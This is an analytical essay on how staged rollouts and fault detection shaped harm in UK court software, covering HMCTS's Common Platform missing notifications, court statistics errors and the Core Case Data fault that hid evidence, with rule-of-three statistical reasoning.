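If an office handles 1,000 cases a week and a fault harms 1 per cent of them, the fault harms ten people a week. The totals below depend on how likely people are to report a harm and how quickly the office responds.

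| Detection probability (*d*) | Weeks from report to fix (*L*) | Harms up to the first report | Harms while the office fixes the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The same fault harms about 22 people in the best case and about 1,050 in the worst. Most of the difference comes from the slow repair, so an office gains very little by collecting complaints diligently and then leaving them in a queue. But poor detection probably slows repairs too. A single report looks like user error, and managers may wait for several before they investigate. If they wait for ten, the first term becomes 10/*d*, which is 20 harms if half of all harms lead to reports and 500 if one in fifty does. The fault that hid evidence in Core Case Data is a real example of slow detection.

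Now suppose the office starts with a pilot of 100 cases a week. The second term shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the first does not change because it does not depend on *n*. The total falls from 22 to 4 in the best case and from 1,050 to 150 in the worst. This large benefit supports the developers' claim that small releases contain harm, but it depends on the pilot lasting until somebody reports the fault.

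A small pilot takes longer to produce that report. At 100 cases a week the fault harms about one person a week, so with a detection probability of 0.02 the first report takes about 50 weeks, compared with five weeks at full scale. A twelve-week pilot would have a 79 per cent chance of ending without a report. If it did, managers would believe the faulty system had passed and extend it to every office, and the second term would return to its full size. With a detection probability of 0.5, the chance of missing the fault this way is below 1 per cent.

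### What a pilot without reported harm can show

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation seems to have no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole surgery. It recommended what is now known as the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If a complication occurs in none of *n* patients, and *n* is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

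The rule assumes that a system harms each case independently with probability *p*, so the chance of no harm in *m* cases is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest harm rate that would still produce no harm one time in twenty. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*m*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The twelve-week pilot covers 1,200 cases, so if nobody is harmed, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3/1,200, or 0.25 per cent.

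That figure assumes the office would have learned of every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. An office that relies on complaints knows only that nobody complained. Complaints occur at a rate of *p* × *d*, the harm rate times the probability of detection, so the rule limits that product to 3/*m* and the harm rate to about 3/(*m*·*d*). With a detection probability of 0.5, the limit for the pilot rises to 0.5 per cent. With 0.02, it rises to 12.5 per cent, so 1,200 cases without a complaint would not rule out harm to one person in eight.

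Medicine has recorded detection rates almost as low as 0.02. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review which found that voluntary systems could miss as many as 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions. Reporting was not always better for severe reactions. In Canada, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. An Australian hospital did much better, reporting 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Doctors see these harms and have a system for reporting them, but a claimant who loses an appeal because of a silent fault has no comparable observer or reporting system.

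*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists sometimes allow for this by multiplying the number of observed cases by up to ten. Multiplying does not help when no cases have been observed, because the result is still zero. The wider bound does help, but it requires an estimate of *d*, which few offices will have tried to make.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such figures makes the result more pessimistic, and that using the rule to compare options can lead to incoherent decisions. The 12.5 per cent above is therefore no reason to think the new software is worse than paper, but it does mean the pilot has provided very little evidence either way.

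An office can improve that evidence without waiting for more complaints. If staff check a random 5 per cent of pilot cases closely enough to recognise any harm, the detection probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, and the upper limit for a clean pilot falls from 12.5 to about 3.6 per cent. Checking 60 cases in twelve weeks is manageable. Random checks also cover people who would never have complained.

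### Harms the model misses

The model gives every harm the same weight, however serious, so it understates the importance of irreversible harm. When a harm cannot be undone, the priority is to prevent the first case, and only testing before release or human review before a decision takes effect can do that.

The model also assumes that harm is spread evenly across users, but in practice it is often concentrated in particular groups. A fault that harms 1 per cent of users overall might harm 20 per cent of a group that makes up 5 per cent of them, such as people who use screen readers. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three applies to subgroups too. Sixty of the 1,200 people in the pilot would belong to this group, so even with perfect detection, a clean record could rule out only risks above 5 per cent for them. With a detection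 probability of 0.02, it could not rule out any level of risk. Even if the software harmed all sixty, there would be a 30 per cent chance that nobody reported it.

Clustering can also weaken the evidence. The rule treats cases as independent, but cases in a pilot at one court involve the same clerks, judges and local habits, so 1,200 cases from one court are weaker evidence than 1,200 from twenty. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* addresses a similar problem in children's dental treatment. The study found no adverse events, but many of the children had received the varnish several times, and a child who tolerates it once may well tolerate it again. The paper therefore recalculates the upper limit for different degrees of correlation.

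Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to learn about through use. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 per case has about a 1.2 per cent chance of occurring during the pilot. In a national service that handles 50,000 cases a week, it would happen about once a fortnight. If it exposed the address of everyone in a domestic abuse case file, or deleted a whole court's records, a single occurrence could do more damage than all the ordinary faults together. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked whether the United States had avoided catastrophes from risky civilian technologies, despite close calls, through luck or deliberate effort. Managers face the same question when a pilot ends without a disaster, and running it for another few months would do little to answer it.

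## Audits of court digitisation: the Common Platform in criminal courts

HMCTS first used Common Platform for real cases in Derby in September 2020, and by August 2023 every criminal court in England and Wales had it. The system keeps the record of each case and sends the court's decisions to the police, prisons, probation officers and the companies that fit electronic tags. If one of those messages goes missing, a court's order may not be carried out. Auditors followed the rollout closely enough to show what HMCTS learned from the first courts and how it used that information.

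### One system for courts and prosecutors

The National Audit Office had concerns about the reform programme long before any court used Common Platform. Its first report, in May 2018, found less progress than expected, rising costs and shrinking benefits. Partly in response, HMCTS extended the timetable to December 2023 and dropped some projects. In their second report, in September 2019, the auditors recognised that HMCTS had listened and that divorce, probate and money claims were at least partly online. But HMCTS had cut the programme's scope again and was still behind schedule. The auditors warned that HMCTS would have to balance the speed of reform against the risk of damaging existing services.

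HMCTS and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, started Common Platform in 2012 and expected to have it in place nationally by March 2018. They decided to replace both organisations' systems with a single new one, although they recognised that this was the riskiest option. They ruled out linking a new court system to the CPS's existing one without fully appraising that option. In 2018 the project board recommended that option after all, but ministers did not approve it. The board adopted it in 2021, and HMCTS wrote off £22.5 million of work on functions for prosecutors.

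The team used agile methods throughout. Short cycles let it change individual features but did little to correct the decision to build a single system, on which all the features depended. They also produced no evidence from live courtrooms for eight years, partly because the team built the prosecutors' functions before the core functions that courts needed. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse would have favoured the link from the start, since it left the prosecutors' working system in place. Officials later told MPs that a single system had matched best practice at the time, and that the CPS had since improved its own system.

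### Derby, then the Midlands

HMCTS planned to start with a group of early adopter courts in early 2020, but the pandemic delayed the start. Derby went first, in September, and in October HMCTS paused the rollout to find out why the system was so slow. An interim evaluation in December concluded that Common Platform was generally working as expected in Derby. It also found that staff had to intervene manually more often than planned, and raised a concern that notifications might not always reach other criminal justice agencies.

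In February 2021, when this limited evaluation of one site was the only one it had, HMCTS decided to go ahead with the national rollout. The rollout began in the Midlands in March, but the last of the 19 early adopter courts did not receive the system until May, so the pilot and the national rollout overlapped for two months.

More evaluations of early adopter courts followed in June and November 2021. They found that administrative work in magistrates' courts, which handle the less serious cases, had not fallen as expected because staff were doing so much by hand. Some raised concerns that legal advisers, the lawyers who guide lay magistrates and record their decisions, were finding it harder to concentrate on the current case because they were still entering the results of earlier ones. HMCTS also tried to measure how long it took to record a result, but the system performed too poorly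 for it to draw a firm conclusion. The evaluations could help HMCTS repair the system, but they came too late to inform the decision to roll it out nationally.

By August 2021 just under half of the courts had Common Platform, and HMCTS paused the rollout again after several major incidents affected the running of courts. The rollout resumed in March 2022 in Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire. From then until October, HMCTS recorded 231 critical incidents that affected users nationally, almost one a day.

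Everyone in a courtroom notices a frozen screen. Another failure, which had begun in June 2021, gave people in court nothing to notice.

### How 3,011 notifications went missing

When a clerk or legal adviser enters a decision, Common Platform produces notices for the agencies that have to carry it out. It sent some of these through a separate email system that could not cope with the volume. HMCTS's chief executive, Nick Goodwin, described the fault to MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The error reports showed the notices as sent because Common Platform had passed them to the email system, and nobody was systematically checking whether they had arrived. Goodwin said HMCTS had been "patrolling the boundaries of common platform in a purist way".

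Between June 2021 and August 2022, 3,011 important notifications failed, about 1 per cent of the total. Goodwin believed that the problem first came to light when a clerk in Wales checked whether an agency had received a particular notification and found that it had not. HMCTS then delayed the rollout to the next courts, in Lancashire and South Yorkshire, by two weeks. It quickly fixed the immediate problem by adding capacity to the email system.

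According to the National Audit Office, HMCTS reviewed all 3,011 cases and looked more closely at 367 that it thought could have affected the outcome of justice. The failure had disrupted a criminal justice process in 23 per cent of the 367, or about 84 cases. In 35 of these, people who should have worn an electronic tag were not fitted with one, some for as long as six months.

Gemma Hewison, the HMCTS director in charge of the reforms, told the committee that HMCTS had found no further offences by the 35 during that time. This is welcome but limited reassurance because, by the rule of three, no offences among 35 people is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about one in twelve, even assuming HMCTS learned of every offence. Some breaches would have been especially hard to find, since the authorities rely on tags to learn that somebody has broken a curfew.

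One MP at the hearing remarked that the people without tags must have noticed. But they had little reason to report it, and a victim relying on the tag for protection might have had no way of knowing it was missing.

The repair was fast, so almost all the damage built up before the first useful report. If that report came after about 84 disrupted cases, the previous section's model gives a detection probability of roughly one in 84, although an estimate from a single discovery could easily be several times too high or too low.

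The case also exposes a weakness in the model's assumption that a fault harms the same proportion of cases at any scale. The email system failed because of volume, and volume grew as more courts joined. A single court might have run for months without overloading it. Even at the national failure rate, only about one notification in 4,500 led to disruption. A pilot would have needed more than 13,000 notifications, each traced to its destination, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one such case. A test before launch would have suited this kind of fault better than a longer pilot. Engineers could have sent dummy notices at national volume and counted how many arrived.

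### Why the warning did not stop the rollout

A warning about notifications had nevertheless come from Derby six months before the recorded failures began. It is unclear whether the concern and the failures had the same cause. But following up the warning properly would have meant asking the receiving agencies what had reached them, and doing so regularly would have exposed the later failure whatever its cause. A weekly comparison of the tags courts had ordered with the tags contractors had fitted might have been enough.

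HMCTS most likely did not act because its procedure did not require it to. The evaluation was favourable overall, and it warned of a problem that might occur. If officials looked for confirmation in the error reports, they would have found notices marked as sent.

HMCTS had criteria for the national rollout, including that it should not make the courts' service worse and that the system should work as expected with a limited number of temporary processes. But the National Audit Office found that HMCTS had not specified how it would judge whether the system met them. "Limited" was not defined by a number or a test, which left a lot of room for interpretation.

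HMCTS originally announced four transitional processes, temporary procedures to bridge gaps between Common Platform and the older systems. By the end of October 2022 it had registered more than 200, along with 250 workarounds. Only 50 of these were still active by then, but court staff said that keeping up with so many temporary processes took time and made it harder to learn the system. If HMCTS had decided in advance to halt the rollout at, say, ten transitional processes, it would have had to do so or openly change its rule.

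When Common Platform could not handle a case, staff had to eject it and enter it again in an older system. HMCTS expected this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, but in December 2021 it found that courts were ejecting a large proportion of cases, and that the proportion varied a good deal from court to court. If a case had several defendants, a clerk had to retype the details of every defendant and every past hearing, and could make a mistake each time.

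HMCTS found some of these weaknesses itself when it reviewed its testing strategy after the early performance problems. Courts were already using the system by then. The review found that new features had no exit criteria to meet before release, and that the strategy paid too little attention to understanding and reducing risks. The people involved were concentrating on getting features onto the platform and knew too little about the quality of each release.

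### The cost of being late

HMCTS was also under pressure to finish. Its 2021 business case scheduled the rollout to end that December. Common Platform was expected to produce about £900 million in benefits, a quarter of the programme's gross savings, and HMCTS's funding fell each year in line with its predicted savings. Pausing the rollout could therefore leave it short of money, even when pausing was the safest choice.

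HMCTS did not ask for a longer timetable in 2021, though it could have, since it was already delaying many projects. It told the National Audit Office (NAO) that it had written the business case in mid-2020, before it could foresee how long the pandemic would last. The NAO concluded that rolling out the Common Platform "without sufficient assurance" had put avoidable pressure on the courts.

HMCTS ran the pilot, commissioned the evaluation, wrote the criteria and needed the savings. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, it was judging its own stages.

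### The case for HMCTS

The auditors also wrote that the system had "undoubtedly improved since its initial rollout" and recognised HMCTS's determination in very difficult conditions. HMCTS paused the rollout after one court because the system was slow, and again for seven months when about half the courts had it. If every court had switched over on a single day in September 2020, all of them would have met the same instability at once. This is evidence that releasing in stages contains harm, at least when the harm is obvious to the people using the system.

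The pandemic made a careful rollout harder. Senior staff had other emergencies, the courts had growing backlogs, and face-to-face training was very limited. HMCTS relied at first on self-guided online courses, which staff in some cases took months before they saw the system. It later added shorter lessons for particular jobs and a live online chat for each court. However, in the same 2021 business case, HMCTS attributed only 3 per cent of the programme's cost increase to the pandemic, as far as it could judge the effects by then, and about two-thirds to earlier underestimates.

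Common Platform also made it easier to trace the cases affected by an error. Hewison said that once HMCTS knew about the missing notifications, it could search the system, identify each affected case and review it with the other agencies. That would be much harder with paper files. She added that courts had sometimes taken a day or so to send out results before, whereas Common Platform sent them immediately. Nobody has published a comparable count of missing notices from before 2020, so the 1 per cent failure rate does not show whether the new system was worse than the old one. The old one could not have continued indefinitely. Goodwin described the magistrates' system, then about 20 years old, as very fragile.

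The court staff, judges and lawyers whom the National Audit Office interviewed were more critical. They saw some advantages, such as seeing cases in both magistrates' courts and the Crown Court, which handles the most serious crimes, but felt that the problems far outweighed these. Pages could time out while a clerk was recording a decision, and the information might be lost. Staff had to check their own high-risk orders, such as bail orders, in a busy courtroom, with fewer quality checks than before.

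Several courts said they were scheduling fewer cases to allow for the extra time. In the year to June 2022, a case in the magistrates' courts cost an average of £113, compared with £93 before the reforms and an expected £81. HMCTS attributed the increase partly to Common Platform and partly to the pandemic and the types of case heard. When a court schedules fewer cases, some defendants and victims wait longer for a hearing. That delay is a drawback of trying out a system in a working court, even though nobody would report it as a software incident.

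### Staff who noticed problems

Staff could see many of these faults but found it hard to get a response. HMCTS told the auditors that it needed specific examples to investigate an issue, while court staff said they had little time between cases to write them up. In the model, this lowers the detection probability. Clerks and legal advisers also complained that they could not see what happened to their reports. HMCTS launched a new feedback system in October 2022, two years after the Common Platform went live in Derby.

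Some staff eventually went on strike. Computer Weekly's *HMCTS continues roll-out of Common Platform despite calls to halt deployment* reported that the system was about to reach Essex despite a planned strike by the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS). *HMCTS cancels part of controversial Common Platform rollout* (Markson, 2024) explains that the dispute ended in March 2023 with several concessions. One let legal advisers and court associates decide which cases to enter outside the courtroom. This fell short of the veto that Collingridge wanted for affected groups, and defendants and victims had nothing comparable.

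Relations then seem to have improved. Goodwin told MPs that only 22 per cent of legal advisers at HMCTS's webinars in November 2022 had been confident that it was dealing with their concerns. By March, 58 per cent of those it surveyed thought it was responding to their needs. HMCTS collected these figures itself, and people who had given up on it may not have attended. Goodwin also said that people under pressure in a courtroom need something better than a minimum viable product.

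### The MPs' report and the government's reply

The Public Accounts Committee took this evidence on 30 March 2023. Asked whether the original rollout plans had been realistic, Goodwin said they probably had been, and blamed the pandemic for what followed. Antonia Romeo, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Justice, compared the programme to redesigning a jet engine in flight. She had commissioned an independent technical review after the notification failure. The review found no technical reason to stop the rollout, but identified problems with data integrity, data sharing with other agencies and how HMCTS tracked and resolved issues. By then, HMCTS was monitoring whether notices arrived and working with other agencies to replace emails with direct links between their systems.

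The committee's report of 30 June found that HMCTS had "consistently underestimated" the scale and complexity of its reforms, according to *HMCTS ‘consistently underestimated’ complexity of Court Reform Programme* (Dunton, 2023). By then HMCTS had extended the timetable for a third time, moving the completion of Common Platform to March 2025. The committee thought that HMCTS had not engaged enough with staff, did not fully understand how the reforms affected court users and the public's access to justice, and could not show what the programme had really cost or saved. It also doubted that HMCTS and the ministry were applying the lessons of the reforms.

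The government's response, published in September, accepted all six of the committee's recommendations and marked five as already implemented. This time HMCTS conceded that it had underestimated the complexity of some reforms. It listed a digital feedback form with set response times, a senior manager responsible for each region, monthly webinars for staff and twice-weekly sessions for defence lawyers. These measures should make it easier for professionals to report faults, but they do little for the people those professionals serve.

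For those people, the government pointed to user surveys, a Ministry of Justice evaluation (published in 2026) and assessments of access to justice. HMCTS had completed four such assessments by early 2023, and those for divorce and probate found that cases from ethnic minority users took longer to resolve. HMCTS was still looking for the causes and had not yet changed either service. It promised to publish the four in autumn 2023 and others into 2025.

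The committee made six recommendations but did not ask HMCTS to set conditions that a release must meet before wider rollout, even though the auditors had described what happened without such conditions. It focused mainly on delay, cost, engagement and savings, and discussed safety mostly in connection with the missing tags.

### Closed cases that stayed open

Between April and June 2024, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice found a second problem that had gone unnoticed for some time. Their data showed some finished Crown Court cases as open and some open cases as closed. The ministry cancelled its June statistics less than 24 hours before publication and later cancelled the September release. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of the quality of criminal court statistics for England and Wales* looked into the causes.

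Common Platform caused part of the error. It has a free-text box for results too complicated for a standard code. Some staff were using the box to record the final result of an offence, which left the case open. This was against HMCTS's guidance, but HMCTS acknowledged that the system's design had inadvertently led staff to do it. In August 2024 HMCTS changed the system so that nobody could record a final result in the box. The investigation also found human error and problems with technology and data coding.

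The Office for Statistics Regulation learned that the free-text problem had come to light only because someone made a freedom of information request about the longest-running open cases. It said that routine monitoring of those cases would have been good practice and could have revealed the problem sooner. HMCTS had learned of the missing notifications also by chance, when a clerk checked one.

About 2,500 cases were wrongly recorded as open, roughly 3 per cent of the open Crown Court caseload. The ministry then found that it had failed to count a similar number of cases entering the Crown Court, so the two corrections largely cancelled out and the trend barely changed. The regulator was examining statistics, so its findings provide little evidence about whether the wrong status affected any defendant or victim.

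HMCTS handled the repair much more rigorously than it had handled the decision in February 2021. It checked about 3,700 cases with suspicious features, such as a weekend hearing. It also drew a random sample of 7,000 cases and required at least 95 per cent to have the same status in the management data as in the court's own system. The national rollout had lacked such a fixed threshold. Every region passed. About 300 cases needed investigation, and around 70 per cent of the mismatches arose because the case had progressed between the data extract and the check. The ministry started publishing the statistics again in December 2024.

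The old magistrates' system, Libra, caused a far larger error. The software that extracted its data did not recognise archived cases as closed, and the ministry had to cut its count of open magistrates' cases by about 80,000, or 20 per cent. HMCTS found the error while modernising its data. Libra's long use had not made its figures reliable, so anyone comparing it with Common Platform should not assume that they were.

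### Common Platform in 2025 and 2026

In early 2024, before the reform programme ended, HMCTS dropped its plan to move Crown Court documents from the Digital Case System to Common Platform. Judges and lawyers had used the Digital Case System since 2016, and they and court staff had said it worked well. According to Markson, Goodwin told MPs that keeping it would reduce the expected savings but protect the courts' performance while the backlog was so high. HMCTS used feedback better than it had in 2021, because it acted before it had disrupted the Crown Court.

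Other decisions also suggest more caution. HMCTS delayed digital versions of two trial preparation forms after finding faults in final testing, and told lawyers to keep using the existing forms. In the year to March 2026, it also paused the rollout of a digital service for private family cases, partly to act on feedback from judges and early adopter sites, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

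HMCTS reported in its March 2025 case study, *Common Platform*, that the system had managed over 2.3 million cases and that tagging forms which once took hours to process now took minutes. It also admitted, "We did not always get it right", and said it had at first focused too much on technical solutions and too little on the people using them. The case study quotes only satisfied users, so its claims about benefits are less reliable than its admission of mistakes.

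Common Platform still produces occasional errors with serious consequences. The annual report lists one alongside the fault that hid evidence in Core Case Data. In October 2025, HMCTS found that 74 restraining orders issued through Common Platform had wrongly included the victim's address. These were about 0.06 per cent of the more than 123,000 issued since 2020, but the disclosure cannot be undone once the wrong person has read the address. HMCTS blamed human error, reviewed every case and added technical controls.

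In *Completing reform Common Platform* (2024), HMCTS promised improvements before March 2025 that would eventually allow it to stop using the old systems, Libra and its Crown Court counterpart, Xhibit. About a fifth of new Crown Court cases since December 2023 had still gone through Xhibit, though the number was falling quickly. HMCTS told the statistics regulator that it expected to close both systems in 2026 or 2027. Its *Leaving the legacy behind* (February 2026) describes Common Platform as the future central hub for all criminal cases and says that HMCTS was still building the tools to move data to it.

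Until HMCTS closes Libra and Xhibit, courts have a kind of rollback for individual cases, because staff can create a case in one of these older systems when Common Platform cannot process it. Closing the older systems will remove that option, so the number of cases that courts still have to move back would be a sensible criterion for deciding when to switch them off.

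## Internal investigations: the Core Case Data fault that hid evidence

Core Case Data, the system for civil, family and tribunal cases, had a fault that sometimes hid evidence from the people deciding a case. The public learned of it in August 2025 from the BBC article *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*, which reported on a leaked internal investigation. HMCTS had applied the last fix seven months earlier. Auditors examined Common Platform while it was still being rolled out to courts, but the evidence about the Core Case Data fault comes mainly from the leak, ministers' answers in Parliament and HMCTS itself.

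### How a stored document could vanish from the screen

Judges, lawyers, caseworkers and members of the public all use Core Case Data, often on the same case. HMCTS explained in its 2025-26 annual report that when several of them acted on a case at the same time, for example by uploading documents, some documents and data fields could become hidden from view.

This brief account fits a common fault that programmers call a lost update. Suppose the record of a benefit appeal contains a list of ten documents. A clerk and a welfare adviser open the case at the same time, and each works from a copy of the list. The clerk adds a medical report and saves a list of eleven. The adviser then adds a letter to the original ten and saves that list, which replaces the clerk's. The medical report is still in storage, but it no longer appears on screen because the screen shows only the documents on the list.

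A fault of this kind would explain why HMCTS and the BBC's sources described the same events so differently. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *HMCTS IT bug could have caused documents to go missing*, HMCTS insisted that the documents had stayed on the system even when users could not see them. The BBC's sources said evidence went missing, appeared lost or was overwritten. Overwriting is worse than hiding because, if someone saves a new address over an old one, the old one may be gone unless the system keeps a history.

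A lost update requires two people to be working on the same case at nearly the same time, so one person testing the software alone would never trigger it. The risk grows as an agency gives more people access to each case, because five users form ten pairs that can collide, compared with one pair for two users. A first version used only by a tribunal's own clerks might work well for months and then start hiding documents once lawyers and judges began using it. Engineers can test for this before launch by having simulated users save to the same case thousands of times and counting the documents.

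It may have been unclear who was responsible for such a test. In a written answer of September 2025, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (Sackman, 2025), the justice minister Sarah Sackman attributed the problem to how services interacted with the shared database, and listed ten main suppliers that had worked on the platform since 2016. When each team builds and tests its own service, faults between the services and the database can easily end up being no team's responsibility. Ministers have since asked HMCTS to deal more systematically with "cross-cutting or architectural risks".

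### Who would have noticed

A judge looking at an affected file would have seen a list of documents with no sign that one was missing. The person who had sent the missing document would have assumed the judge had read it. To notice the fault, someone had to know what the file should contain and also see what the judge saw.

The BBC reported that the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which hears appeals about benefits and child maintenance, was probably the worst affected. The hidden material included medical records, which can determine the outcome of a disability benefit appeal.

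HMCTS told the Law Gazette that only a small number of documents had been inaccessible. It argued that people at the hearing had other ways to get them. In benefit appeals, the body that made the original decision, usually the Department for Work and Pensions, prepares a bundle of evidence, and the appellant can add to it. If a document were missing from the bundle, HMCTS said, "it would be picked up in the hearing". In child protection cases, the local authority's lawyers usually prepare a bundle, which the fault did not affect.

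This defence is convincing for cases with lawyers. Pink Tape's *Court Service Cover Up?* (2025), a blog post by a family barrister, describes how lawyers compile the bundle, make sure the judge has it, point out the key documents and check that the judgment refers to them. The barrister therefore doubted that the fault had caused many miscarriages of justice, but called it a disaster because nobody knew. The barrister also recalls that signed-for paper bundles used to vanish and that documents emailed to a court often did not reach the judge. Both still happen, so some of these cases might have lost evidence under the old arrangements too.

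The same author expected more risk in urgent hearings and in cases where someone had no lawyer. Many benefit appellants represent themselves. The department's bundle contains its own evidence, so the papers most at risk were probably those the appellant sent in later, such as a letter from a GP. Mentioning the letter at the hearing could reveal that the judge does not have it, but an appellant who thinks the judge has already read it has little reason to bring it up. The tribunal can also decide an appeal without a hearing. HMCTS's other safeguards probably worked in most cases, but its evidence does not show that parties and judges "always" had the documents they needed, as it claimed.

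A minister was more candid about a different problem, lost papers in the county courts. In a parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the minister accepted that further losses had gone unrecorded, for example because they had not led to a complaint.

### From the first warning to disclosure

People affected by a fault can get a remedy only after staff detect it, managers acknowledge it, engineers correct it and the agency discloses it. At HMCTS these four steps took more than six years.

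| Step | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by staff | Senior technical staff warned of data loss | From 2019 |
| Acknowledgement by managers | HMCTS identified the fault, and a briefing later rated the risk "high" | 2023 to March 2024 |
| Correction | HMCTS applied the final fix | January 2025 |
| Disclosure | The BBC reported the leak, and HMCTS then contacted the parties in one appeal | August to October 2025 |

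HMCTS introduced the software in 2018. One of the BBC's sources described "general horror" at its design and a long history of data loss. The dates of the fault are less certain. The leaked report mentions warnings from 2019, whereas the Law Gazette dates the technical problems from 2020 to January 2025. The earliest warnings may have concerned other losses, since the investigators were looking at data loss and corruption in the benefits tribunal generally, or the fault may be older than the official dates suggest. Either way, staff were already reporting lost data before the period that HMCTS later examined.

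In a March 2024 briefing prepared for HMCTS's chief executive, officials initially rated the risk to proceedings as "high" and harm to court outcomes as "very likely", and predicted severe damage to the agency's reputation. After a limited check, HMCTS decided that the risk to all cases was low and that it needed "no further checks". Alex Chalk, then Lord Chancellor and the minister responsible for the courts, says nobody told him.

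An employee then made a formal whistleblowing complaint. A senior IT professional from the Prison Service led the investigation, and the investigators interviewed 15 witnesses and examined incident logs and diary entries. In November 2024 they reported "large scale" data breaches. They also reported that HMCTS had taken years to react and still did not know how much data the faults had corrupted or whether the faults had changed any outcomes. HMCTS deserves some credit for giving the job to someone outside its management, though the Prison Service belongs to the same ministry.

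Sackman said HMCTS had treated the repair as a priority, but between one and two years passed from the official identification of the fault to the final fix. That is close to the 100-week delay that caused most of the harm in the earlier model of detection and repair. The final fix came more than five years after the first staff warnings.

### 109 appeals out of 609

HMCTS lowered its assessment of the risk based on a check of only some of the benefit and child support cases from the most recent three months, although it thought the fault had been present for several years. The check identified 609 cases with potential issues. A team selected 109 of them for further investigation and found one with a "potentially significant impact".

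The team found one serious case in the 109 it checked, so there could be more among the 500 it left out. If it chose the 109 at random, the same rate would mean four or five more, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 25. If it chose the most worrying cases first, there would probably be fewer. The BBC did not report how the team chose. The team had already identified the other 500 cases, and checking them would have shown how many of those 500 were serious.

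The briefing also relied on the assumption that court staff would spot anomalies and correct them by hand as part of their normal work. This assumption made it easy to conclude that little harm had occurred, but the check needed to establish whether people noticed hidden documents.

Sources inside HMCTS called three months of data "totally insufficient". Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that it made no sense to claim the faults had no impact after looking at a limited set of cases. Three months was a reasonable place to start, particularly for a team working by hand. But HMCTS stopped there even though it had found a potentially serious case, which was good reason to search further back.

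### Why one case in 455 does not mean 1,500

HMCTS widened the search after the BBC's report. In an answer on 21 October, *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (Sackman, 2025), the minister said HMCTS was using new digital tools to analyse about 700,000 cases, covering the whole period affected. In the first phase it had reviewed 455 "potentially affected" cases. One lacked a document that a judge confirmed could have changed the outcome. HMCTS had told the parties they could ask for the decision to be set aside and the case reheard. A month earlier, Sackman had told Parliament there was no evidence that outcomes had been affected.

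The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* calculated that a ratio similar to that found in the 455 reviewed cases would mean around 1,500 affected cases across all 700,000. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio can't be applied to all 700,000 because the 455 were not a random sample. HMCTS reviewed them because they showed signs of the fault. If a hospital examined 700,000 chest X-rays, recalled 455 people with a suspicious shadow and found one cancer, it would be wrong to conclude that 1,500 of the 700,000 had cancer.

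The rate of one in 455 can apply only to other potentially affected cases, and Sackman did not say how many there were. If there were 455 in total, one was affected. If the tools had eventually flagged 5,000 (an invented figure), the same rate would suggest 11 affected cases, but with only one confirmed case to go on, any number from one to about 60 would be plausible. Even if HMCTS had drawn the 455 at random from all 700,000 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 40 affected cases to about 8,500.

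Ben Maguire, a Liberal Democrat MP, made a larger mistake when he told The Independent that 700,000 cases might be affected, which was the number HMCTS was searching. Describing the October result as one case in 700,000 would be equally wrong, because HMCTS had reported closely reviewing only 455, and the result for the rest depended on how well its tools detected the fault.

HMCTS could have tested the tools by checking a random sample of cases by hand. The Office for Statistics Regulation recorded that HMCTS had checked 7,000 randomly chosen criminal cases when it repaired the court statistics in 2024. If it had checked 7,000 benefit appeals by hand and found no hidden document, the rule of three would have put the 95% upper limit at about 300 affected cases in 700,000. That is still a wide margin, but the estimate would not have depended on software that might miss the same problems its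 designers had missed.

### The figure of 0.002 per cent

Sackman promised that Nick Goodwin, HMCTS's chief executive, would write to the Justice Committee of MPs when the checks were complete, to say how many cases were affected and what had happened to them. Goodwin's first letter, *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (Goodwin, 2025), is dated 11 November. That evening the BBC broadcast *The IT bug that's caused chaos in the courts* (Harte and Navanayagam, 2025), which reported that HMCTS had by then checked hundreds of thousands of appeals. The committee wrote to Goodwin on 14 November (*Correspondence to Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, Justice Committee, 2025). Goodwin wrote again on 1 December and on 19 March 2026. All four letters concerned checks on data in the civil and family courts and the tribunals.

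HMCTS's annual report, published in July 2026, put the proportion of cases affected at 0.002 per cent. HMCTS had contacted the parties and offered them the chance to have the decision set aside and the appeal reheard. It had also introduced better monitoring and alerts, so it should depend less on somebody noticing a missing document.

The percentage is hard to interpret because HMCTS did not state the total behind it. If the total is the 700,000 cases in the review, 0.002 per cent is 14 cases. But the 455 potentially affected cases reviewed by October already made up 0.065 per cent of that total. HMCTS may therefore have counted only the cases in which a hidden document could have mattered. Or it may have used a much larger total, which would have to be about 23 million for 455 cases to be 0.002 per cent. That is roughly as many cases of every kind as HMCTS receives in five years. The first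 explanation fits better with the offer of new hearings, and would mean that the fault may have changed the result for about 14 people or families.

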